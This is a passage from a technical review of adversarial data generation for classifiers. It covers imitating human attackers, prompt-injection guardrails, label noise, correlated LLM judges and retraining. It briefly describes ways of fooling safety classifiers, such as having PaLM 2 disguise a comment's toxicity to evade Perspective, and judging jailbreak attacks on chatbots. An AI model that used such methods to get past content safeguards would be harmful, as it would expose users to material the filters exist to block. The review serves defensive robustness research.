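### Two ways to imitate attackers

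Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tested whether a generator can make one round of human attacks more useful. They used the 16,946 training examples from round 1 of Adversarial NLI, in which people wrote hypotheses to fool BERT-Large. They trained a generator to write similar examples, trained BERT-Large on its output, and tested BERT-Large on rounds 2 and 3, which neither model had seen.

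A stronger generator might improve the classifier just by passing on its own knowledge of the task. Sinha and colleagues therefore chose T5, a language model about as good at natural language inference as the classifier, BERT-Large. On the ordinary dataset MultiNLI, T5 gets 91% and BERT-Large gets 89%.

Their simpler method, direct imitation, works as follows:

1. T5 receives a context and a label, and learns to predict, word by word, the hypothesis that a person wrote for them.
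2. T5 then writes up to 100 new hypotheses for each training example. The main results come from about 850,000 of these, or 50 for every human example.
3. The classifier, which has already learned from the human examples, trains on the new ones. Each keeps the label that T5 received.

Nothing in this method checks the labels. T5 may receive the label "contradiction" and write a hypothesis that is merely neutral. Imitation with controlled exploration (ICE) tries to prevent this by steering T5 towards the intended label:

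1. T5 learns two tasks from the human examples: writing a hypothesis from its context, and predicting the label of a finished example.
2. The developers freeze T5 and train a small linear classifier to predict the label from T5's internal activations.
3. T5 begins a new hypothesis. At each word, the program makes ten small updates to T5's parameters to reduce the loss L_label + λ · L_copy.
4. When the hypothesis is complete, the program restores T5's earlier parameters and moves to the next example.

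L_label is the linear classifier's loss for the intended label, and L_copy measures how badly T5 predicts the original human hypothesis. The weight λ was 0 for natural language inference and −1.5 for hate speech, where the negative value pushes the new text away from the original.

Unlike ToxiGen's steering method, ICE favours words that fit the right label. Neither ICE nor direct imitation checks whether the classifier under test makes a mistake, so the new texts are difficult only to the extent that they keep what made the human texts difficult.

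The linear classifier is weak, with 71% accuracy on MultiNLI, and would probably mislabel unfamiliar attacks, so the program generates attacks from the same examples it used to train that classifier. As a result, T5 mostly recombines phrases from those examples. It produced "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" from human-written sentences about the population of Nassau County and about a resort called Crystal Mountain. A full run takes about 100 hours of GPU time.

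### Results on later human attacks

The table shows the classifier's percent accuracy on each round's test set. TextFooler and BERT-Attack automatically replace words in the human examples. The "ordinary" rows use the same imitation methods on SNLI and MultiNLI, whose writers weren't trying to fool a model.

| Added to the human round 1 data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
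| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Direct imitation, ordinary examples | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| ICE, ordinary examples | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation, round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE, round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Imitating the attackers raised accuracy by up to 11 points on both later rounds, far more than imitating ordinary examples did. ICE's lead on round 2 is uncertain because its standard error over three runs was 2.9 points. The two methods also mixed human and generated data differently during training, which could explain some of the difference between them.

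Random guessing among three labels is right about 33% of the time. The original classifier did slightly worse than that on rounds 2 and 3, which contain only examples that had fooled a model, so part of the improvement only brings it up to chance. The best results are 10 points above chance on round 2 and 7 points above on round 3. Word substitution helps slightly on round 3 but still leaves the classifier below chance.

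The comparison with TextFooler may also be unfair to word substitution. After training on TextFooler's examples, the classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 7% on MultiNLI and from 82% to 13% on SNLI. A classifier that gave every example the same label would get about a third right. Examples that were merely unhelpful shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so something may have been wrong with the training or the labels.

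Imitation also reduced ordinary accuracy, though much less. BERT-Large's accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 86% to 77% after training on the human attacks, and further to 69% with direct imitation or 66% with ICE.

Surprisingly, direct imitation of round 1 alone raised accuracy on round 3 slightly more than adding the 45,460 human examples from round 2, which raised it from 29.4% to 38.4%. When the generators imitated both rounds, accuracy reached 42.3% with direct imitation and 42.8% with ICE. That was a gain of about 4 points over the human examples alone, down from about 11 when the generators imitated only round 1.

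The gains were smaller on hate speech. Sinha and colleagues imitated attacks from round 2 of the Dynabench dataset, the first adversarial round, and tested on rounds 3 and 4. ICE raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 on round 3 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round 4. These gains are about the size of the standard errors, so they could be due to chance. Direct imitation slightly lowered both scores. The human data came in matched pairs, mostly with opposite labels, and T5 often wrote text that resembled one member of a pair but had the other's label. Both methods did much better on unseen examples from round 2, raising AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 or 0.84.

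### How many human examples the generator needs

Sinha and colleagues also trained the direct-imitation generator on smaller samples of round 1. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after training on the generator's output:

| Human examples given to the generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generated data | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| 100 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| 500 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
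| 1,024 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| 8,192 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| All 16,946 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.1 |

A generator trained on 100 human examples made the classifier worse on every round. Training the generator on 1,024 examples instead improved the classifier's accuracy on both later rounds, but using 8,192 examples added almost no further improvement on those rounds.

The higher scores in the last row probably come from using more generated text. Sinha and colleagues describe every row as using 10,000 generated examples, but elsewhere they report the last row's scores for 850,000, and only 41.8%, 32.3% and 36.3% for 10,000. If those figures are right, human examples beyond the first thousand or so brought no clear benefit when the amount of generated text stayed the same.

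In every row, the classifier had already trained on all 16,946 human attacks, and only the share given to the generator varied, so this doesn't mean that a project needs only a thousand. More generated text doesn't always help. Increasing it from about 850,000 examples to 1.6 million lowered accuracy on all three rounds.

### Can developers predict which generator will help?

Training a classifier on every candidate dataset is expensive, so developers would like a cheaper way to judge a generator's output. Sinha and colleagues examined three common measures:

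- Attack success is another name for the fooling rate.
- Label accuracy is the share of texts with the right label. They judged it by reading 100 texts from each method.
- Distributional similarity is how closely the generated texts as a whole resemble the human attacks. They used MAUVE, a score that compares two collections of texts through their vectors in a language model.

| | Attack success | Label accuracy | Later accuracy on round 2 |
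|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98% | 51% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 87% | 39% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 88% | 78% | 43.4% |

TextFooler's output was also more similar to round 2 than direct imitation's was, presumably because TextFooler changes only a few words of a human attack. TextFooler therefore beat direct imitation on all three measures, but direct imitation improved the classifier and TextFooler made it worse. Sinha and colleagues conclude that none of the measures can be used to predict which method will help against future attacks. The classifier even learned something useful from direct imitation's labels, which is especially odd because only 39% of them were right, hardly better than random labels.

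A counterexample shows that a measure can mislead, but not that it has no predictive value. All the clear counterexamples here involve TextFooler, whose classifier collapsed on ordinary data. Of the two imitation methods, ICE scored higher on all three measures. It also did better on rounds 1 and 2 and almost the same on round 3, which is roughly what a developer would have expected from the measures.

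The samples are also small. If TextFooler and direct imitation had equally accurate labels, a gap as large as 51 to 39 would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. The attack success of direct imitation is calculated from only the 39 texts with correct labels.

Sinha and colleagues report no statistically significant correlation between any measure and later accuracy, but they had too few datasets to detect one. Label accuracy, for example, had correlations of 0.19 to 0.47 with accuracy on the three rounds. Each was calculated from only three datasets, so it would have had to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

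Across the four datasets with attack success rates, including the human one, attack success had a correlation of −0.98 with round 1 accuracy. The paper reports a p-value of 0.20, but the correct value for four datasets is 0.02. Higher attack success therefore went with less useful data, although TextFooler accounts for most of that pattern too.

Similarity may be a poor guide because it combines two properties. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) separates fidelity, how close each generated text is to some real one, from diversity, how well the generated texts cover the range of real ones. A generator that rewrites a single attack a thousand times has high fidelity and low diversity.

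Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write seven datasets of maths problems, each based on between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in an existing dataset, and trained a small language model on each. The models' accuracy rose with the diversity of the dataset (a correlation of 0.97) and had no significant relation to its fidelity. But they deliberately varied diversity while fidelity stayed nearly constant, so the experiment couldn't show much about the effect of fidelity. They also tested problem solving, and a classifier might respond differently.

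### When new people attack the improved model

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody attacked their improved classifiers. People had written the examples in rounds 2 and 3 earlier, to fool RoBERTa. Someone attacking the new classifiers would look for examples that still fooled them. The improved classifiers did better on a fixed set of attacks, but they might be just as easy to fool with new ones.

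*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* does include new attackers. The model reads a passage and has to pick out the words that answer a question. The researchers generated training questions in four steps:

1. They took passages from Wikipedia.
2. A model marked phrases in each passage that could serve as answers.
3. A language model, BART, wrote a question for each phrase. It had learned from 10,000 ordinary human questions and from human questions that had fooled earlier models.
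4. Six question-answering models tried every question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the question stayed. If not, but at least two agreed on another answer, that became the new label. The program dropped the rest.

The filter in step 4 tends to keep questions that the models can already answer, so many of the surviving questions weren't decoys, but they were still useful. Together with a filter on the marked phrases, it raised the F1 score of a model trained only on generated questions from 32.8 to 45.9 on the hardest set of human adversarial questions, even though the two filters removed a third of the training questions. F1 here measures the overlap between the words of the given and correct answers. Better labels therefore seemed to help when the generator was held fixed.

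Imitating attackers also helped on that test set. Models trained on generated imitations of adversarial questions scored 33.3, compared with 22.3 for models trained on the same number of generated imitations of ordinary questions.

For the human test, the researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to one of four models without telling them which. Workers earned $0.20 per question plus $0.50 for each confirmed error, and could write up to 50 questions. An expert checked every apparent error. The researchers calculated an error rate for each worker and averaged these rates, so that a few prolific workers couldn't dominate the result.

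| Training data | Workers | Questions | Error rate | F1 on hardest fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human questions | 33 | 705 | 20.7% | 26.4 |
| With human adversarial questions | 40 | 798 | 17.6% | 53.1 |
| With 314,811 generated questions as well | 32 | 820 | 8.8% | 58.0 |
| With a further 1.5 million generated questions | 30 | 769 | 12.3% | 57.8 |

With the first batch of generated questions, workers failed more often and spent longer on each question, so the average writing time per confirmed error rose from about 10 minutes to about 28.

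Scores on the fixed set were a poor guide to these differences. Human adversarial questions doubled the score but lowered the error rate by only three points. The generated questions then added five points to the score and halved the error rate. The last two models had nearly equal scores, but people fooled the one trained on more generated data more often. This difference may be due to chance, since there were only about 30 workers per model.

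We can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from imitating attackers and how much from extra data, because no worker faced a model trained on imitations of ordinary questions. Workers also wrote only about 25 questions each, which gave them little time to find the new model's particular weaknesses.

### Attacks missing from the sample

An imitator may also fail to produce kinds of attack missing from its sample. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, tested this with toxic comments that annotators had sorted into five kinds, such as threats and insults. They left out one kind at a time and gave each generation method 25 comments of the other kinds. They then counted how many of the new comments belonged to the missing kind and fooled Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier.

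No method did this in more than 6% of its comments. One method asked PaLM 2, a large language model, to explain a comment's toxicity and then disguise that toxicity. When identity attacks were the missing kind, its comments fooled Perspective 57% of the time, but none of the successful comments was an identity attack.

Lal and colleagues also had PaLM 2 suggest types of toxicity common on forums and rewrite each comment to fit one. For identity attacks, this lowered the fooling rate to 22% and raised the share of comments that met both conditions to 5%. These figures are approximate because PaLM 2 also judged each comment's type, and it was 76% to 86% accurate on human comments.

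These methods worked from prompts and a handful of comments, so a generator trained on thousands of attacks might do better. But a developer who wants new kinds of attack probably has to ask for them explicitly or go back to human attackers.

### Imitating ordinary users

Developers of a new application often have plenty of harmless messages but almost no attacks to imitate. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) generate attacks that imitate the style of harmless messages. They built guardrails for two financial applications at JPMorgan Chase. One guardrail detects prompt injections sent to a search engine for financial reports, and the other detects off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot.

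Their method borrows the structure of a GAN but changes written instructions instead of network parameters:

1. A language model, the generator, receives real harmless queries and a definition of what the guardrail should block. It writes queries that the guardrail should block, either from scratch or by altering real ones.
2. Another language model, the discriminator, receives one real and one generated query. It picks out the generated one and explains its choice.
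3. The program summarises which features gave generated queries away and which made them pass as real.
4. A prompt optimizer rewrites the generator's instructions to avoid the giveaways and encourage the convincing features.

The cycle repeats until the optimizer finds nothing worth changing or reaches a set limit. The guardrail is not part of this cycle, so the cycle does not select for queries that the guardrail gets wrong. The discriminator also outputs only a choice and the reasons for it, without the probability that rejection sampling would require.

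Lakara and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma-3-1B, on equal numbers of real harmless queries and generated unsafe ones. For comparison, they trained it on queries from a single pass of the generator, without feedback. The tests used only real, human-labelled queries. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe categories, so a guardrail can't get a high score by doing well only on the more common category.

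| | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.66 | 76% | 0.92 | 95% |
| One pass | 0.45 | 73% | 0.86 | 92% |
| Calling every query safe | 0.44 | 77% | 0.45 | 80% |

The last row follows from the make-up of the test sets. The off-topic set had 154 safe and 46 unsafe queries, and the injection set had 467 safe and 114 unsafe. Fence's off-topic guardrail was slightly less accurate than a rule that blocks nothing, though it did catch some unsafe queries. The sets are also small, and Fence's three-point lead in off-topic accuracy amounts to about six queries. The larger difference in macro F1 is therefore better evidence that the feedback helped.

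Lakara and colleagues first tried to improve the discriminator's instructions along with the generator's, as in a GAN. The original instructions told the discriminator to judge only by language, such as fluency and coherence. The first revision described real queries as safe and synthetic ones as harmful, and told the discriminator to look for harmful content. Later revisions kept this rule.

This drift was almost inevitable because every real query was harmless and every generated one was unsafe, so the discriminator could always find the generated query by looking for danger. But under the new instructions, its feedback would no longer make the generator's style more realistic. The generator could fool it most reliably by writing harmless queries, which would enter the training data as mislabelled decoys. Lakara and colleagues therefore froze the discriminator's instructions and optimized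 only the generator's.

The guardrail can also use a query's source as a shortcut, because all its unsafe training examples are machine-written. If it did, it would call nearly every real query safe, and the off-topic guardrail from the single pass scored close to what that would produce. If the generator also wrote harmless queries, machine writing would no longer identify the unsafe ones, and the discriminator could compare real and generated queries that were equally safe.

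## Checking that the classifier is really wrong

A loop collects an example when the classifier's answer differs from the recorded label. Sometimes the classifier is wrong, and sometimes the label is.

### How label mistakes pile up

Suppose a classifier with two possible answers gets 2% of 1,000 examples wrong, and 3% of the labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's errors. On average, the examples divide up like this:

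| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 950.6 | 29.4 |
| Classifier wrong | 19.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose that 97% of the labels on 1,000 examples are right, and that the classifier is right 98% of the time, whether or not the label is. The classifier and the label would then disagree on about 49 examples, 29.4 where the label is wrong and 19.4 where the classifier is wrong. If the loop collects these disagreements as classifier errors, about 60% of the collected examples will have wrong labels. The loop also misses any example where both are wrong, because there are only two possible answers and so the classifier and the label agree.

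For a classifier error rate e and a label error rate n, the share of label mistakes among the apparent errors is

n(1 − e) / [n(1 − e) + e(1 − n)]

With n fixed at 3%, the share rises as the classifier improves:

| Classifier error rate | Apparent errors per 1,000 | Real errors | Share that are label mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 218 | 194 | 11% |
| 5% | 77 | 49 | 37% |
| 2% | 49 | 19 | 60% |
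| 1% | 39 | 10 | 75% |
| 0.5% | 35 | 5 | 86% |

Retraining reduces real errors but leaves wrong labels almost unchanged. A better challenger helps only if it finds more real errors without producing more wrong labels. ToxiGen's steering produced more wrong labels when the prompts were toxic.

In Adversarial NLI, verifiers confirmed 62% of the classifier's apparent errors in round 1 and 49% in rounds 2 and 3, when the classifier was stronger. Some of the unconfirmed errors were examples the verifiers disagreed on rather than label mistakes.

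Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge for AI models, may have suffered from the same effect. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the exam's organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes this filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its answer fully. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since revised the exam in *HLE-Verified*.

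### Asking several people

The usual remedy is to have two people label each apparent error and a third break ties. If each person independently mislabels 5% of the time, this keeps nearly all of the 19 real errors in the first example but, on average, only 0.2 of the 29 label mistakes. It takes about five labels per real error, or about 15 if the classifier's error rate is 0.5%.

The calculation is too optimistic if verifiers make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose half of the mislabelled examples have wording that misleads 60% of readers. About 65% of these misleading examples pass the check, and a third of all examples that pass are mislabelled. Adding more verifiers makes this worse, because a larger group is more likely to have a misled majority.

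Some projects therefore bring in experts. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes four rounds of hate-speech data written by trained annotators. In round 1, a second annotator checked every entry and objected to 1,011 of them. Experts excluded 385 of these and kept the rest after settling their label or wording. From round 2 on, three to five people checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier, and experts reviewed any entry that at least two of them objected to.

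Developers can also give writers a reason to be careful. *Models in the Loop* (2021) describes a question-writing project that paid a bonus only for confirmed model errors, as Wallace and colleagues did. The project also removed the work of anyone whose questions were valid less than 80% of the time.

### Knowing the label in advance

When a challenger writes text for a given label, the text comes already labeled, but nothing guarantees that the label fits. For example, the automatic filters that Lippmann and colleagues used didn't check the labels supplied by their human and model writers.

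Edits with a known effect are safer. Zhang and colleagues generated negatives by breaking one requirement of a query, so the new documents should have been irrelevant. This works only if the language model makes the edit as planned.

Vidgen and colleagues had annotators make edits of this kind, changing almost 15,000 entries just enough to reverse the label, for example by replacing the target of an insult with the local council. Another annotator checked each edit. The developers later found 18 pairs in which both versions had the same label. That is very few, but it doesn't include edits that reversed the recorded label without reversing the meaning. Editing also keeps the search close to existing examples and requires someone who knows which changes affect the category.

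### Relevant passages labelled as negatives

Document retrieval is a good test of how mislabelled decoys affect training. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches, people looked at only a few passages per query, so many relevant passages have no label. Developers who mine hard negatives assume that unlabelled passages are irrelevant, so they can mistake relevant ones for decoys. As a retriever improves, it ranks more of these unlabelled relevant passages near the top.

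*RocketQA* (2020) reports a manual check of top-ranked, unlabelled passages for 100 questions. About 70% were relevant or nearly so. The researchers then compared retrievers by MRR@10, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage and is shown here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Negatives in training | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Passages that answer other questions | 33.3 |
| With unchecked hard negatives | 26.0 |
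| With checked hard negatives | 36.4 |

Training the retriever on unchecked hard negatives made it worse than training it without any. The researchers checked them with a slower model that reads the query and passage together, and kept only passages it scored below 0.1 for relevance. In their own manual evaluation, the model's selections were more than 90% accurate.

More recent projects use language models as judges. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for relevant passages among the negatives of about 680,000 queries, then rechecked the flagged queries with the more expensive GPT-4o. GPT-4o found at least one relevant "negative" for 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO queries, or 67%, although the text of the paper gives 56%. On HotpotQA, the figure was only 6%. GPT-4o-mini flagged two thirds of all the queries, so using it first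 avoided only about a third of the calls to GPT-4o.

*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used openly available Qwen3 models on the same seven datasets. The judge copies the part of each passage that answers the query, if there is one, and ranks these excerpts. It relabels a negative as relevant if the negative's excerpt ranks above the one from the original relevant passage, and removes the negative if its excerpt ranks lower. Negatives that don't contain an answer remain negatives.

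Both groups trained the same small retriever, E5-base, and measured average NDCG@10 on 16 datasets:

| Treatment of suspected relevant "negatives" | Judge | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Left as negatives | none | 50.8 |
| Whole query removed | GPT-4o | 50.6 |
| Only those passages removed | GPT-4o | 51.1 |
| Relabelled as relevant | GPT-4o | 51.5 |
| Some relabelled, others removed | Qwen3-32B | 52.1 |
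| Some relabelled, others removed | Qwen3-8B | 50.1 |

Removing whole queries discarded about half of the training data, which cancelled out the benefit of cleaner labels. Relabelling did better because it also gave the retriever new relevant passages to learn from. All these differences are much smaller than RocketQA's, probably because most of the affected queries had only one or two relevant passages among about 25 negatives.

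The smaller Qwen model made the training data worse. On average, it relabelled 3.1 and removed 3.9 of the ten negatives per query, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 for the larger model. It presumably misclassified true negatives as answers and removed useful hard negatives.

A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to whether it will help. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 500 query-negative pairs, kappa was 0.31 for Qwen3-8B and 0.37 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o-mini scored about the same as Qwen3-8B, 0.32 on a different set of 670 pairs, yet relabelling with GPT-4o-mini alone raised NDCG@10 to 51.4. GPT-4o reached only 0.39. When a query asked which of two named magazines was about food, GPT-4o marked passages about other food magazines as relevant.

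### When people disagree

Searching for a classifier's errors tends to turn up examples that have no single right label. *Defuse* (2021) reports that annotators agreed slightly less about images from regions where a classifier erred than about other images.

In the hate-speech project, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3. Writers had begun to base their entries on real hateful posts, and the share of hateful entries with subtle or implicit hostility rose from 15% to 24%. The alpha figures also count objections to an entry's realism or to the type of hate, not only disagreement about whether it was hateful.

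Agreement rules remove many of these examples. If 60% of people would choose the writer's label, the example has a 65% chance of passing a two-out-of-three vote but only an 8% chance of passing a unanimous vote of five. A strict rule removes more mistakes, but it leaves mostly clear cases, so the classifier learns little about the subtle ones. If members of a targeted group recognise an insult that other readers miss, a majority vote may delete it as a label mistake.

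Developers can keep the votes instead. If three out of five people call a post hateful, they can train the classifier with the loss

−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

where p is the classifier's probability that the post is hateful. The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, whereas training on the majority label alone pushes p towards 1. This requires several labels per example, and developers can no longer simply count errors. A classifier that gives the post a 45% probability of being hateful disagrees with the majority, but it is closer to the vote than one that gives 99%.

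Other disagreements come from badly written examples, which aren't worth keeping. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), validators rejected questions such as "What is the person doing?" when the picture showed several people doing different things. The project then collected ten answers to each question that passed. Thakur and colleagues dropped queries such as "what color is amber urine?" that had more than seven apparently relevant negatives, because these queries were probably ambiguous.

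### When the judge makes the same mistakes

If a model judge misreads a text in the same way as the challenger, it confirms the wrong label, and a mislabelled decoy enters the training data. If it makes the same mistake as the classifier, the loop discards a decoy that exposed a real error. Developers can find mislabelled decoys by rereading the ones they kept, but they must also reread the rejected ones to find decoys that were discarded by mistake.

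Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

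Using several judges therefore helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges based on five small open models had a ρ of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate at recognising the better of two responses, but their ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8% each, two of them would both be wrong on about 5% of examples instead of 0.6%.

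If the three judges in Kazoom and colleagues' loop have errors as closely correlated as those of the three frontier models, their unanimous verdict is only slightly better evidence than a single judge's verdict.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent but doesn't always make the majority vote more accurate. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel of 11 judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. On one dataset, its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. On another, it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those three.

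A different kind of model may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model designed to make decisions, even when they used more computation.

These comparisons mostly use ordinary examples, while a loop's judge sees candidates that a search has already selected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges under conditions closer to a loop's. The researchers attacked four chatbots, kept the replies that one automatic judge called harmful, and compared four other judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did little better than chance. They were specialised safety models rather than the newest general ones. The selection also removed obvious refusals, which would have been easy to judge, but a loop selects its candidates in much the same way. One of the attacks tries up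 to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge many chances to call a harmless reply harmful.

In the example at the start of this section, a judge that is 90% accurate on the 49 apparent errors leaves 14% of the remaining examples mislabelled. If the judge is only 60% accurate on them, half of the remaining examples are mislabelled, which is only slightly better than the 60% mislabelled before filtering.

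An LLM judge's accuracy may also depend on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

Developers can estimate how many label mistakes remain by having people relabel a random sample of the confirmed decoys. If 20 out of 100 are mislabelled, the share in the whole set is probably between 12% and 28%, and developers can reduce the reported number of classifier errors accordingly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends a similar correction for attack success rates. Developers can also relabel a random sample of the rejected candidates to estimate how many real errors the judge wrongly rejected.

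## Retraining and repeating: what each round adds

Once the decoys have passed the label check, the developers retrain the classifier on them, either alone or mixed with older examples. The mix affects how much of its earlier improvement the classifier keeps.

### Why errors alone aren't enough

Suppose a classifier separates threats from harmless messages with 98% accuracy, and the developers train a new one only on the messages the first one got wrong. A classifier that always gave the opposite of the first one's answer would score 100% on this training set and 2% on real traffic. Nothing in the data prevents this outcome, but training rarely goes that far because developers usually start from the old classifier's parameters and change them only slightly.

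Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a model loses an earlier ability through later training. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new set. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which covers further training of a large language model, describes replay as simple and effective.

*Continual Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (CARL) of False Data Injection detection* (2024) measured how quickly forgetting happens. The researchers alternated between training a detector of falsified measurements and training an attacker. The first retrained detector started from the previous detector's parameters, yet its accuracy on the original attacks fell from 71.6% to 23.6% during training. On average, accuracy on an attack fell by a factor of 1.7 after one further iteration, 2.3 after two and 3.1 after three.

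Replaying a little of the old data during later training can prevent most of the damage. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a language model that had trained repeatedly on the same worked solutions. After later training on other material, its score fell 13.1 points more than that of a model that had trained on its solutions once. When 2 of the 32 examples in each batch came from the old data, the difference shrank to 1.1 points. In a harsher test, replay reduced the loss from 36.1 points to 3.8.

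Training on errors alone doesn't always make a classifier worse. Kazoom and colleagues started with a classifier trained on SNLI and compared confirmed errors alone with several mixtures:

| Test set | Before | Errors only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 88.5% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial NLI | 75.0% | 79.1% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 54.7% | 69.2% | 72.0% |

Retraining on errors alone improved accuracy even on SNLI, where forgetting should have been easiest to see. The generator's prompts included SNLI examples, so the new data probably resembled the old. The best mixture had one original example for every four errors. An equal mixture was barely better than errors alone on SNLI and MultiNLI, so preventing forgetting can't be the only reason the ratio matters.

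Kazoom and colleagues also account for forgetting when they choose which errors to add. Their program groups the errors into clusters, and a small network selects some of the clusters for retraining. The network's reward is the classifier's improvement on difficult validation examples, minus penalties for any decline on ordinary ones and for the amount of data used.

### Weighting the rounds

Adversarial NLI trained each new model on all the earlier data plus the latest round. Vidgen and colleagues also kept all their data, but they repeated some parts more often than others and used validation data to choose the ratios. They trained their fourth model on one copy of the ordinary data, five copies of round 1, a hundred of round 2 and one of round 3. Round 2 therefore made up about 60% of the training examples, and round 3 less than 1%.

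The table shows macro F1 on each round's test set:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 1 alone | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 4 alone | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Ordinary data and rounds 1–3, each once | 91.2 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 73.9 |
| The same data with chosen ratios | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

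A classifier trained on round 4 alone did worse on round 4's test set than classifiers trained only on earlier data. Each classifier was trained separately, so the low scores come from gaps in each round's coverage rather than from forgetting earlier data.

The balance of labels within a round also matters. Hateful entries made up 65% of round 1. After training on it, the second model correctly classified 91% of the hateful cases in HateCheck, a separate set of short tests, but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the first model did.

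Later rounds seemed to add less. The fooling rate fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The annotators were becoming more skilled, so the classifier may have improved between the last two rounds even though the rate barely changed. But adding round 3 to the training data raised the score on round 4's test set only from 74.8 to 76.0, about as much as scores varied between training runs. It also slightly lowered the score on round 3's own test set.

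### What three rounds can guarantee

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, ask whether a loop could keep improving a classifier under ideal conditions. Their model has these parts:

- **The target distribution** covers all the inputs of interest. The starting data may follow a somewhat different distribution.
- **The approximate learner** turns any training distribution into a classifier. If a perfect classifier exists, the learner's classifier has an error rate of at most e on that training distribution.
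- **The error distribution** is the target distribution restricted to the inputs that the current classifier gets wrong. The challengers find every kind of error, in its natural proportion. Decoys that passed both the error filter and the resemblance filter would follow this distribution.
- **A round** consists of training a classifier and collecting its error distribution. The next training distribution is an equal mixture of the starting data and all the error distributions so far.

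The final prediction is a majority vote of the classifiers from all rounds. If the learner were perfect, no classifier would repeat an error from an earlier round. At most one classifier would then be wrong on any input, so a majority vote of three would always be right.

With an approximate learner, some errors overlap. Call the first three classifiers A, B and C, and suppose the starting data match the target:

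1. A is wrong on at most e of all inputs.
2. B trains on a mixture that is half starting data and half A's errors. Its error on the whole mixture is at most e, so it repeats at most 2e of A's errors. A and B are therefore both wrong on at most e × 2e = 2e² of inputs.
3. C trains on three equal parts, so it repeats at most 3e of A's errors and 3e of B's. Its overlap with A is at most 3e². B may be wrong on up to 2e of all inputs, so C's overlap with B is at most 2e × 3e = 6e².

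The vote is wrong only when at least two classifiers are wrong, which happens on at most a fraction 2e² + 3e² + 6e² = 11e² of inputs. This reduces the error from order e to order e².

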